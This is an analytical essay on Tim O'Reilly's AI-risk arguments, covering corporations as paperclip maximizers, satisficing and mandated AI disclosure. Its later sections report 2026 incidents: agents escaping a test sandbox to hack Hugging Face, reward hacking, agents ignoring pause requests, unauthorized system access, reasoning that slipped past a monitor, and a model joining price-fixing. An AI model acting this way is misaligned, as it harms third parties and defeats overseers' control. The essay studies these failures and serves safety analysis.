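# Tim O'Reilly on AI risk, from runaway markets to mandated disclosure

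## The 2017 argument that the market is already a rogue AI

Tim O'Reilly is an American technology investor and writer who founded the publisher O'Reilly Media, known for its programming books and technology conferences. Since 2017 he has argued that much of the near-term danger from artificial intelligence comes from the goals people give to large automated systems, and that the financial market is the biggest such system to have gone wrong. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Tim O'Reilly* (2017), the host, Byron Reese, credited him with popularizing the terms "open source" (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and "Web 2.0" (websites that grow more useful as more people use them). O'Reilly's book *WTF? What's the Future and Why It's Up to Us* came out in October 2017, and his later proposals for regulating AI companies start from its eleventh chapter.

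The chapter uses several terms from AI research. An objective function is the quantity a system works to maximize, such as a chess program's probability of winning. The system does whatever raises that quantity and ignores anything its designer left out of it. O'Reilly mostly says "fitness function", a term from evolutionary computing, and sometimes "master algorithm". The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. This is hard because nobody can write down everything they care about, so designers pick a stand-in. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose owners tell it to make paperclips. It becomes very capable and resists anyone who would switch it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Without malice toward anyone, it sacrifices everything else to the goal, including people.

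A fitness function can also be a good one. In an earlier chapter, *Managing a Workforce of Djinns*, O'Reilly explains the idea through Google's search team, which aims at relevance. One of its signals is the "long click", when a user follows a result and doesn't come back, presumably because they found the answer. A user who returns at once presumably did not. Facebook aimed at engagement and most valued the clicks that kept people on the site. O'Reilly thinks Google was fortunate because its measure stayed close to what its users wanted, while Facebook's did not. So to make his case against the market, he has to show both that the market has a goal and that this goal is a bad stand-in for what people want from an economy.

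### A third kind of AI

Chapter 11, O'Reilly Media's *Our Skynet Moment*, opens with the Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011, then defines three kinds of AI. Narrow AI does a particular task. O'Reilly's examples are IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Apple's Siri. General AI would learn any task on its own, and in 2017 he called it "still the stuff of science fiction". He adds his own category, hybrid AI, for a system of people and algorithms that acts as one. Google's search engine is an example, since it ranks pages by combining what vast numbers of people link to and click on. O'Reilly compares the humans in such a system to microbes in the gut of a larger organism, but concedes that this is "at best a metaphor".

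A financial market fits the definition well enough. It pools the judgments of millions of people into prices, and software does more and more of this work. According to the book, programs already made over half of all stock trades. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one man's manipulation drove the Dow Jones index down 1,000 points in 36 minutes. The index regained 600 points within minutes. John Thain, who ran Merrill Lynch, said in 2009 that modelling one slice of a single collateralized debt obligation, a security built from bundled loans, took about three hours on one of the fastest computers in the country. He thought hardly anyone had understood what they were doing with these products.

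O'Reilly's main claim is that the design of a system determines its outcomes. He calls trading speed and opaque securities "only the tip of the iceberg", and he picks 1981 as the turning point, long before programs made most trades. His argument would be about as strong or weak if people still shouted every order across a trading floor. This makes the words "rogue AI" somewhat less dramatic, but it also makes the claim easier to check, because it is a claim about economic history.

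### How share price became the goal

The history in the O'Reilly Media chapter begins after the Second World War. O'Reilly relies on the political economist Mark Blyth, who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2016 that postwar governments saw lasting mass unemployment as a threat to capitalism itself, so they made full employment their goal. This worked for a time, but then wages and prices began to push each other up. When everyone has a job, workers can leave for a better one, so employers raise pay to keep them and then raise prices to cover the higher pay. Blyth invokes Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure loses its value once policymakers target it for long enough.

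In the 1970s low inflation replaced full employment as the goal. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, strictly capped the money supply, which brought inflation under control by the early 1980s but also led to very high interest rates and high unemployment. O'Reilly points out that inflation helps debtors and erodes the wealth of capital owners, so the new goal had winners and losers. He counts weaker unions among the policies that supported it, but that part of the sequence doesn't really work, because the law he names, the Taft-Hartley Act, dates from 1947, when full employment was still the goal.

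Then, in O'Reilly's words, "a bad idea took hold". In September 1970 the *New York Times Magazine* published the economist Milton Friedman's essay "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". Friedman reasoned that an executive who spends company money on good causes is choosing causes for shareholders who may not support them, so it is better to pay out the profit and let shareholders choose. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling published "Theory of the Firm", about the conflict between a company's owners and the professional managers who run it for them but have their own interests. O'Reilly says that all three meant well, and that later readers of Jensen and Meckling concluded that companies should address this conflict by paying executives mostly in stock. Such pay gives a chief executive a strong reason to raise the share price.

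Jack Welch, the head of General Electric, put the doctrine into practice. In a 1981 speech called "Growing Fast in a Slow-Growth Economy", he announced that GE would sell or close any business that was not first or second in its market and growing faster than that market. GE would no longer keep a unit because it gave a town its jobs or served its customers well. "That was our Skynet moment," O'Reilly writes, referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers. Welch retired with a fortune of nearly $900 million, and in 2009 he himself called shareholder value "a dumb idea".

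By then, on O'Reilly's account, it made no difference if executives changed their minds. Chief executives who put other interests first risk being fired or sued. Founders who keep voting control still need a rising share price, because they pay their staff in stock and the staff can leave. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told him of the head of a Fortune 100 company who wept as she described trying to bring social value into her decisions, until the market's punishment forced her to reverse course. The story is anonymous and secondhand, so it proves little, but the mechanism is plausible. This is also the closest parallel with the paperclip maximizer, because Bostrom's machine also defeats attempts to change its goal.

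Some of O'Reilly's own examples show the limits of the parallel. He praises the customer-owned outdoor retailer REI and the fund manager Vanguard, which belongs to its own funds, as proof that other models succeed. He also praises Amazon for defying the financial markets and investing for the long term. These companies could opt out of the market's demands, which would be impossible with a rogue AI like Skynet. Friedman also said that executives should make money within the law and ethical custom, a condition that O'Reilly does not quote and that a paperclip maximizer does not have. O'Reilly would probably answer that companies help write their own constraints, and he does complain about bank regulators who come from the banks. But that is an argument about captured government, and it would call for a different remedy.

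### The figures, and what a buyback does

O'Reilly's evidence on where the profits went comes from William Lazonick, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell. From 2004 to 2013, according to the book, Fortune 500 companies spent $3.4 trillion, or 51% of their profits, buying back their own shares. Dividends took another 35%, which left 14% for reinvestment. O'Reilly Media's endnotes cite a paper Lazonick wrote for the Brookings Institution in April 2015. Lazonick describes a shift since the mid-1980s from "retain-and-reinvest" to "downsize-and-distribute".

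In the other headline figures, wages fell from nearly 54% of US GDP in 1970 to 44% in 2013, while corporate profits rose from about 4% to nearly 11%. The endnotes cite a March 2013 article by Derek Thompson in the *Atlantic*, with updated data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

O'Reilly calls what buybacks produce "fake growth". For example, a hypothetical company earns $100 million a year and has 50 million shares, so it earns $2.00 a share. If it buys 5 million of those shares and cancels them, the same $100 million covers 45 million shares. Earnings per share rise 11% to $2.22, even though profit hasn't changed. A chief executive whose bonus depends on earnings per share would still benefit.

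So far the example leaves out the cash the company spends. Suppose the shares trade at $40, twenty times earnings. Buying 5 million of them costs $200 million, which reduces the company's value from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. Divided among the remaining 45 million shares, that is still $40 a share. The company was probably also earning a return on the cash. If that return was 5% after tax, losing it cuts profit to $90 million and brings earnings per share back to $2.00.

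O'Reilly writes that buybacks raise earnings per share "and thus the stock price". That follows only if investors look at the ratio and overlook the cash spent, or if the share price was too low to begin with. Warren Buffett made the second point in the shareholder letter that O'Reilly quotes, where he says that whether a repurchase creates or destroys value depends entirely on the price. In the example, each remaining share is worth $38.89 if the company overpays at $50, and $41.11 if it buys at $30. The arithmetic also leaves out taxes. O'Reilly cares about another omission, which is whatever else the company might have done with the $200 million.

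### How well the economics holds up

Jesse Fried and Charles Wang of Harvard made the most direct reply to payout figures like Lazonick's, in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019). They start with a figure even higher than his: from 2007 to 2016, companies in the S&P 500 index paid out about 96% of their net income in buybacks and dividends. They object that this ignores the shares companies issue for cash, as pay for employees and to buy other firms. When Fried and Wang subtracted those issues and included all US public companies, net payouts fell to about 41% of net income. They also found that investment and companies' cash holdings grew over the decade, which is evidence that firms did not lack money to invest.

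A simpler problem with the 14% is that accountants deduct wages, training and most research spending before they arrive at a profit, so the figure leaves out much of what companies invest in their future. A firm that doubled its research budget would report a lower profit and might well show a higher payout ratio. O'Reilly makes this mistake in the Voices in AI interview, where he says that only 15% of corporate profits go back into growing businesses and hiring people, even though profit is what remains after wages are deducted.

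A narrower version of the chapter's claim survives. Large companies did distribute most of their reported profits to shareholders, and Fried and Wang accept the gross figures. Part of what they subtract to reach a net payout of 41% is stock that companies issue to their own employees. O'Reilly complained that such pay, which goes most generously to those at the top, makes managers serve the share price, and the lower net figure doesn't address that concern about motive.

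Totals can also hide a change in the kind of investment. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, whose 2015 paper O'Reilly cites, found that scientists at large companies had published fewer research papers since 1980, with no matching drop in patents. That looks like a retreat from basic science, which a rising research budget could hide. O'Reilly also cites a 1997 estimate by Charles Jones and John Williams that US research spending was less than a quarter of the ideal for society. This estimate supports his case less, because any firm that can't capture the full benefit of its discoveries will spend too little on them, no matter whose interests it serves. The weakest part of the case is the idea that buybacks use up money companies would otherwise have invested. Buffett's explanation, which O'Reilly reports, is that companies buy back shares because they see nothing better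 to do with the cash.

The income shares also overstate the shift. The 54% and 44% figures count only wages and salaries, leaving out employers' spending on health insurance and pensions. That spending grew over those decades, so the share going to total compensation fell by less than ten points. And 1970 was a recession year with low profits, which exaggerates their rise to 2013. A real shift remains after both corrections, but its cause is uncertain. O'Reilly himself mentions other possible causes: globalization, the slowdown in productivity that the economist Robert Gordon dates from 1970, and, in the interview, research by David Autor and others on "superstar" firms that pull away from their rivals. He offers no way to tell how much of the change is due to shareholder value and how much to these other causes.

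Laura Tyson, who had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, raised a different objection with O'Reilly over dinner. She said that most jobs are in small businesses, not large public companies, so he should be careful not to overstate the role of financial markets in the economy's troubles. In the O'Reilly Media chapter, he uses her warning to support his own argument, writing that her comments reminded him that the ideal of maximizing profit has "metastasized from financial markets and so shapes our entire society".

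This is a weak answer. The mechanism O'Reilly describes in the chapter, with its stock-based pay, buybacks and activist investors, does not exist at a family plumbing firm. He has to rely on cultural influence instead, and he gives no evidence of how far that influence extends. He could have argued that large companies set the terms for the small ones that supply them and compete with them, which would at least have given a mechanism. Tyson may have overstated the point a little, since a Small Business Administration figure in O'Reilly's endnotes for a later chapter is half of private-sector employment, but that is still a large part of the economy that his mechanism does not explain.

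### The December essay

O'Reilly took the argument to an AI conference in San Francisco in a keynote, *Our Skynet moment* (2017). He returned to it that December under the heading "The runaway objective function" in *What'd I miss?*, an essay on what had happened since he finished the book. He starts from Bostrom's paperclips and Elon Musk's variation, in which a strawberry-picking robot keeps improving until it decides that people are in the way of more strawberries. O'Reilly says Facebook's newsfeed already fits the description. Its designers built it to show people more of what they liked, commented on and shared, and thought this would bring friends closer together. He says they also fed partisanship and opened a door to spammers and Russian bots, without meaning to.

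O'Reilly goes on to say that the economists who wanted companies to maximize profit likewise never meant to gut the economy, increase inequality and create an opioid epidemic. He gives no argument for the opioid claim in the essay or in the book's chapter on the market. He had also been more careful about Facebook in the book. In its chapter on fake news, published on O'Reilly Media's site, he writes that the pursuit of engagement "may have led Facebook in the wrong direction" and notes that many of the false stories of 2016 also spread by email, where no newsfeed algorithm was promoting them.

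The heading was new, though the idea was not. O'Reilly writes "fitness function" in the chapters on algorithms, fake news and the market, and O'Reilly Media's index to the book has an entry for that term but none for "objective function". He seems to make the opposite mistake about the image that goes with it, dating it too late. He recalls taking up Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice in talks he gave after writing the book. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey enchants a broom to fetch water for him, the brooms multiply, and he searches his master's spell book for the words to stop them. The broom already appears in chapter 8, alongside the djinns of Arabian mythology, who grant a badly worded wish to the letter.

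The broom suits O'Reilly's argument better than Skynet because Skynet acquires a will of its own, while the broom only keeps doing what Mickey asked. O'Reilly says the thing to fear about AI is "not that it will get a mind of its own, but that it won't". In the interview, he rejected *Terminator* outright as a guide to the dangers of the time. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer also never departs from its instructions, so O'Reilly is closer to Bostrom than his jokes about science fiction suggest. They disagree about how capable an obedient machine has to be before people should worry about it. In the essay, O'Reilly also admits that he wrote too little in the book about powerful people who would deliberately use AI against others, a danger that remains even when the machine does exactly what its owner wants.

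O'Reilly also doesn't settle who is to blame. In the book he blames the market, and says that Google and Facebook are "in its thrall as much as any one of us". In the essay he wants society to hold accountable "those who manage the master algorithm", but he doesn't name them, and the chapter gives little reason to think such people exist. Facebook's engineers can rewrite the newsfeed because one company owns the code, but no one person can change the rule that share price comes first, because it is built into pay contracts, tax law, business-school teaching and the habits of fund managers. By 2023 O'Reilly was calling the companies themselves paperclip maximizers, which at least identified organizations that a regulator could contact.

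## The 2023 case against putting superintelligence first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 business and technical leaders signed it, including the developers of the most important AI systems. O'Reilly responded on June 15 with *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023). In 2017 he had described the financial market as a whole as the runaway system, but now he applied the idea to individual companies, writing, "We have already created a race of paperclip maximizers."

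O'Reilly borrows a phrase from the British science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who calls corporations "slow AIs". Mike Loukides of O'Reilly Media had already combined the two men's arguments in *Maximizing paper clips* (2019). In Loukides's summary, Stross holds that businesses maximize their stock prices at any human or environmental cost. O'Reilly's examples include fossil fuel companies that deny climate change, food companies that encourage obesity, and once-idealistic internet companies that built addictive products and then resisted attempts to restrain them.

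### Overseers who share the machine's reward

Unlike Bostrom's factory, a company has people in charge. O'Reilly grants that executives and boards often try to restrain it, but he says they fail because "we have given the humans the same reward function as the machine". "Reward function" is another of his names for the objective function. For the humans, it takes the form of stock options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed today.

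Suppose a director has options on 100,000 shares at $40 each, and the shares trade at $50. The options are worth $1 million if exercised now. If the board withdraws a harmful but profitable product and the share price drops to $42, the options are worth $200,000. The director's options have lost 80% of their value, while an ordinary shareholder's stock has lost 16%. O'Reilly thinks environmental and social targets have had little effect on companies because this incentive remained in place.

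His main example of a company resisting oversight is Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. By his account, Purdue lobbied regulators to limit their planned warnings to doctors about the drug's risks, and marketed it as non-addictive. The company eventually faced consequences, but by then most of the damage was done. O'Reilly made his 2017 claim about opioids without an argument, and this account at least supplies one.

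Purdue is an odd example for an essay about stock pay, though, because the Sackler family owned it privately and its managers faced no stock-market pressure to raise a share price. Ordinary greed by owners who kept control explains the case at least as well as the shareholder-value doctrine does. If so, the problem is older and wider than that doctrine, and paying executives differently would not have prevented it.

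O'Reilly then extends the argument from companies to AI. "AIs are created, owned, and managed by corporations, and will inherit their objectives," he writes, so there is little hope of building AI that serves human flourishing until companies do. This is plausible but incomplete. A company that wants profit will tend to train its models toward whatever sells, but a model learns whatever behavior scored well in training, which may not be what anyone at the company intended. A charity with no interest in profit could have the same problem.

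O'Reilly also says that models such as GPT-4 inherit human biases because they learned from a vast record of human speech. He argues that people should change themselves, not just correct the models. This is hard to reconcile with his heavy emphasis on corporate goals, since a model would pick up human faults from its training text no matter who owned it.

### Enough of several things

The remedy he proposes for the goal itself is to have several. He quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, telling him that humans "don't optimize. We satisfice." The economist Herbert Simon coined the word for the way people actually decide. They settle on what would be good enough for each thing they care about, and take an option that meets all of those levels. (O'Reilly traces the idea to Simon's "1956 book *Administrative Behavior*", which actually came out in 1947. Simon introduced the word in a 1956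 article.)

For example, a newsfeed that optimizes for engagement always picks the posts with the highest predicted engagement. A satisficing one would accept any selection that brought in enough engagement to cover costs and kept false stories below some limit. It would gain nothing from further engagement. O'Reilly compares money in a business to gas in a car. The driver has to watch the gauge, but the trip "is not a tour of gas stations". He wants the other goals built into the reward function from the start, and calls for research on how to train models that way.

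It's a sensible research goal, but some of the original difficulty remains. Somebody has to choose the limits and find a way to measure whether the system has met them, and a system can game a measured limit just as it can a measured target. A company that is satisfied with enough profit also has to survive among competitors that want more.

### What O'Reilly does and doesn't dispute

O'Reilly says that Bostrom's scenario sounds far-fetched, but he doesn't dismiss the extinction statement or say that an AI catastrophe is impossible. He calls the alignment problem "not just a far future consideration", which implies that it matters both now and later, and he disagrees with people who would wait. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked for regulation but suggested applying it only to future, more powerful systems. O'Reilly calls this a mistake and wants registration, disclosure and auditing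 for the models that already exist. In his last sentence he hopes that designing an AI "that will not destroy us" may be what saves us, which suggests that he does see some danger.

Others have taken the same comparison much further. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, called corporations artificial creatures that already share our world, and considered the risk of a robot takeover very small. Loukides wrote that we may never have an artificial general intelligence, and that talking about future paperclips is a way to avoid dealing with present ones. He also argued that getting today's systems under control is the only way to learn how to control later ones. O'Reilly's argument depends only on the milder claim that work on present systems is useful preparation.

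### Objections to the company comparison

Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published an essay on this theme in BuzzFeed in December 2017, the same month as O'Reilly's essay on runaway objective functions. An excerpt on the New Savanna blog, *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022), shows that Chiang also started from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking robot. He wrote that technology billionaires imagine a superintelligence that will stop at nothing because that is how they run their companies.

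The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that companies resemble future AIs, since both are non-human optimizers that can know what people value without having any incentive to act on it. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, for example, but the company earns nothing from that knowledge. He denies, however, that this resemblance could count against the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that man-made ones will never exist. He adds that the worry began with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with billionaires.

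Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, who was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to look at it. One of them pointed out that Stross used companies as a historical guide to how AI would probably develop, without calling the fear absurd. O'Reilly's position is much like Stross's. Alexander's objection holds against Kuipers and Loukides if they meant the comparison as a reason to worry less about AI, but it doesn't apply to someone who says that companies show how alignment fails.

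Yudkowsky makes more specific objections in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A company is better than any individual at work it can divide up. Boeing can design a far better airliner than one engineer could, but a lot of thinking can't be divided that way. A company the size of Microsoft, trying to play the board game Go in 2010, could have picked out its strongest player and would not have played much better than that person. Garry Kasparov won when he played chess against a team made up of the rest of the world. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the example of ten thousand average physicists, who together would probably have failed to discover general relativity. An AI might come up with strategies no human has imagined, while a company depends on somebody in it having the idea.

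Companies also have no advantage in speed. More staff can get more done in a week, but nobody thinks any faster, so regulators and rivals have time to react. O'Reilly's essay contains evidence that this is often too little time. He complains that bank regulators were slow to respond to mortgage-backed derivatives before the financial crisis, and those regulators were dealing with institutions that mostly ran at human speed.

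To grow, a company has to hire strangers and get them to understand one another, whereas an AI could run more copies of itself, which Yudkowsky expects to cooperate perfectly. An AI could also rewrite its own methods of thinking. Companies rarely manage anything like that, and according to Arbital, their attempts tend to end in bureaucracy.

The most important difference for O'Reilly is that companies need people, while a paperclip maximizer has no employees who could refuse to carry out its plan. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of going to prison, and even a tobacco company's employees might balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips.

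Neither writer was answering O'Reilly. Alexander was responding to Chiang, and the Arbital page names no one who holds the view it criticizes. It says that calling corporations "the real danger", without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely, is "derailing". That criticism mostly doesn't apply to O'Reilly's June essay, because he doesn't ask anyone to stop worrying about AI. But Yudkowsky's list weakens the lesson O'Reilly draws. Fines, prosecutions, whistleblowers and public shame restrain companies because they affect the people inside them. If corporate governance fails as often as O'Reilly says even with those tools, it is a discouraging model for governing systems that most of them wouldn't affect.

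### The same comparison as a reason to worry more

Some people accept the comparison and conclude from it that AI is more dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, often describes the fossil fuel industry as a profit-maximizing machine with human parts that has so far outmaneuvered the rest of humanity, even though people have known about the danger for decades. If such a machine can outmaneuver people, they have more reason to fear an AI that is faster and doesn't need human parts.

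*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some bargaining power. As AI takes over the work, people lose that power, even if no AI plots against anyone. This may be the best available version of O'Reilly's argument, since the danger comes from institutions that pursue the wrong goals, and AI removes the dependence on people that used to restrain them. It also makes corporate misalignment and existential risk hard to rank, because in this account the first leads to the second.

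The law professor Paul Weitzel is more hopeful. In *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (2024), he says that corporate lawyers have worked on the alignment problem for a century under other names. They speak of "agency costs" when a manager doesn't serve the owners, and of "corporate purpose" when they ask whether a company serves society. Weitzel tested a corporate structure with several tiers of governance on AI systems and found that it improved control and performance over a single agent. He puts the comparison to more practical use than O'Reilly's essay does, but a test on cooperative systems doesn't show how the structure would hold up against a system trying to get around it.

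### Two judgments and the summer of 2026

In 2017 O'Reilly called general AI "still the stuff of science fiction". In April 2023, two months before the alignment essay, he wrote that AI systems did what they were told, at least for now. He presented both judgments as provisional, and the second held for about three years.

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026), OpenAI's employees didn't direct the models to do this and didn't know about it for several days. In September Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The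 models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, but later decided that the models' behavior was misaligned. OpenAI initially saw the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security issue, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

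O'Reilly mentions the Hugging Face breach in *Human-Pilled* (2026), an October essay about what human expertise is still worth. "Left to itself, an agent just runs," he writes. It tries to work out its task, but not necessarily in the way people would want. He returns to Mickey Mouse and the brooms, and says "We're at about that stage" with AI agents.

Earlier in the essay he says that all the knowledge in a model does nothing until a human sets it in motion. He adds in parentheses that this "is changing a little" as people give agents long-running tasks, "and we will have to come to grips with it". "A little" is much too weak. His claim is still literally true of the breach, because OpenAI's staff did start the tests, but the agents then kept going for days and broke into another company that nobody had told them to target. O'Reilly's main complaint in *Human-Pilled* is that AI labs think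 about job losses and how to keep AI from going rogue, but not about how to create new economic opportunities for people. So his priorities have hardly changed since 2023, even though the distinction behind them, between present harms and a future loss of control, has become less useful. By the summer of 2026, losing control of an AI system, at least for a few days, was a present harm too.

### Badly specified goals, and what they don't explain

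On O'Reilly's account, a system will pursue its target in ways its makers never intended. Much of what OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) fits this closely. The company names reward hacking, which means getting a high score in an unintended way, as a primary driver, and says that training had reinforced such behavior. Another driver was persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the extra work did not raise their scores.

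This also shows a limit of satisficing. The test required one correct answer, which is a "good enough" target rather than a quantity to maximize. That limit didn't help, because an agent that can't reach the target by permitted means has as much reason to break the rules as one maximizing without limit. O'Reilly would be right to reply that he asked for several goals at once, and that staying within bounds should have been one of them. That goal would have had to outweigh finishing the task, and the agents needed an acceptable way to give up.

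Other parts of OpenAI's account fit less well. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate, divided up the work and took on goals from one another. One of them noted, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Nobody had given them that goal, even through a badly written instruction, whereas Disney's brooms only carry water. The agents also weren't the perfectly coordinated copies that Yudkowsky describes, since they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

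Anthropic's incidents look simpler at first. Each involved a single model working on its assigned task, with no sign of further goals, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The missing instruction seems to have mattered a great deal for Claude Opus 4.7. The model identified its target as a real company but proceeded on the assumption that it had permission. When researchers reran parts of the episode with hints that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often.

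Claude Mythos 5 is harder to explain by the objective function alone. It kept saying that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Clearer evidence did not meaningfully change what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The company looked for a cause in the model's training and found no single one. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward wasn't directly encouraging it.

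Commentators disagree about how strange this is. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and O'Reilly's image of mindless brooms is closer to that view. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly ordinary. The evidence supports O'Reilly on how the trouble began, but the agents' borrowed goals and Mythos 5's reasoning are good reasons to agree with Mowshowitz on the rest.

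The human overseers also failed, as one would expect from O'Reilly's argument. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand what the agents' communication meant. That describes a breakdown in communication and isn't evidence that anyone ignored the warnings to protect the value of their stock. Anthropic found a kind of failure that O'Reilly's essay doesn't consider, in which the overseer had no bad incentive. When Anthropic tested a new automated monitor on the Mythos 5 case, the monitor missed it because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

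The claim that AI inherits its owner's pursuit of profit gets the least support. The media scholar Nick Couldry revived it in November 2026 in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism*, which takes the labs' warnings about runaway models as pointing to a computational power driven solely by profit-seeking. But the models were trying to pass security tests, and passing them earned nobody any money, though competition may well have made the labs hurry. The closest match to O'Reilly's prediction is a case Anthropic mentions only as background. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical.

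## The 2023 proposal for mandatory disclosure and audits

O'Reilly's call for registration, disclosure and auditing in his alignment essay grew out of research on older software. By October 2020 he was a visiting professor at University College London, leading a project on how the big technology platforms extract rents. He explains in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* that economic rent is income above the competitive rate, collected through an advantage in ownership, information or power. He worked with the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Ilan Strauss on one kind, attention rent, which a platform earns by using its control over what people see.

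Amazon was one of their cases. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (2024), Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato describe a $37.7 billion advertising business in which sellers pay to appear above results that may be better. They dispute the usual defense that shoppers who get poor results will go elsewhere, arguing that shoppers depend on the ranking to judge what is good, so many keep clicking whatever is at the top. That lets Amazon charge sellers for being visible at all.

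Only a search company knows how many people click on its results and how much it earns from them. In a 2021 report, *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragons*, the three and Josh Ryan-Collins argued that the rules for the 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with their regulator, help big technology firms hide their market power. For instance, a free product has no sales to report, so it can have a billion users and barely appear in the filing. The journal version, *Regulating Big Tech* (2023), proposes that platforms disclose the operating metrics they already use internally, such as monthly active users. They would also have to disclose how they make money from attention and report results separately for each product. A commentary in Gulf Times made the same case and set a threshold of $5 billion in annual revenue, which would require disclosure about Apple's AirPods and Microsoft's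 Azure.

O'Reilly also wanted the numbers to be comparable. In April 2021 he examined Jeff Bezos's last shareholder letter as head of Amazon, which added up the value the company had created for shareholders, employees, customers and suppliers. Bezos had measured that value differently for each group.

### Accounting rules for AI

O'Reilly applied all this to AI in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023). The essay is dated 15 June on O'Reilly Media's page but 14 April in O'Reilly's own archive. The April date makes more sense because the essay responds to an open letter from March.

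AI companies already measure and control their models. They train them on human ratings, pay people to attack them (red teaming), filter their output and collect huge amounts of data on how customers use them, but regulators see almost none of this. O'Reilly wants companies to regularly report these existing metrics to regulators and the public. If models do what they are told, he writes, "What we need to know is what they are being told." His proposal follows from his argument about objective functions, because the metrics a company uses to make decisions show what it is really aiming for.

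O'Reilly models his proposal on financial reporting. US public companies have to follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP). If a firm sells a three-year subscription for $300 up front, it generally counts $100 of revenue a year under GAAP. Without a common rule, a competitor could count all $300 at once and appear to have earned three times as much that year.

In *One Year Later*, a reposted essay with a new foreword, O'Reilly (2025) describes how generally accepted accounting principles came about. After the crash of 1929, a private association of accountants proposed the term and began to standardize methods that businesses had developed over centuries. Laws passed in 1933 and 1934 then required companies selling stock to the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and report truthfully in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants.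 Since 1973 a nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written the rules. The SEC enforces them, and outside auditors check the accounts.

O'Reilly wants the same division of labor for AI, with an independent body to set the standards, a regulator to enforce them and auditors with access to the companies' systems. Smaller and private companies would have to report too. A 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press would use securities law itself to cover private AI companies. O'Reilly also backs a public ledger of incidents, proposed by the AI safety researcher Heather Frase, and suggests testing by outside laboratories. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical devices. Certification is voluntary, but most manufacturers get it because buyers trust it.

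In April 2023, O'Reilly was vague about which metrics he meant. He gave the best example in *AI regulation* (2025), where he asks for the number and success rate of attempts to evade a model's safeguards.

### One number, from company to regulator

Suppose a company samples a million chatbot conversations from one quarter to measure how often its model gives harmful answers. In 50,000 of them the user asks for something the company forbids, and in 1,000 of those the model complies. The company divides the 1,000 by all conversations and reports a rate of 0.1%. A competitor with an identical record divides by the forbidden requests and reports 2%. Customers comparing the two rates would think the first chatbot was twenty times safer.

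Under a common standard, both companies would use the same denominator and report 2%. The standard would also have to define a harmful answer and specify how to draw the sample and whether to count answers that a filter blocks before the user sees them.

Next, an auditor draws 10,000 forbidden requests at random from the first company's logs and has its own staff grade the answers. They find 260 harmful answers, or 2.6%. Chance would rarely shift the rate in a sample of that size by more than about 0.3 percentage points, so the auditor looks for a cause and finds that the company's automatic grader misses harmful answers in languages other than English. The company corrects its report.

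The regulator now has a figure it can compare across companies and over time. If the rate jumps to 4% after an update, the regulator can ask why, and it can penalize a company that lied. But the standard doesn't determine whether 2.6% is acceptable. That is a separate decision, which O'Reilly leaves for later.

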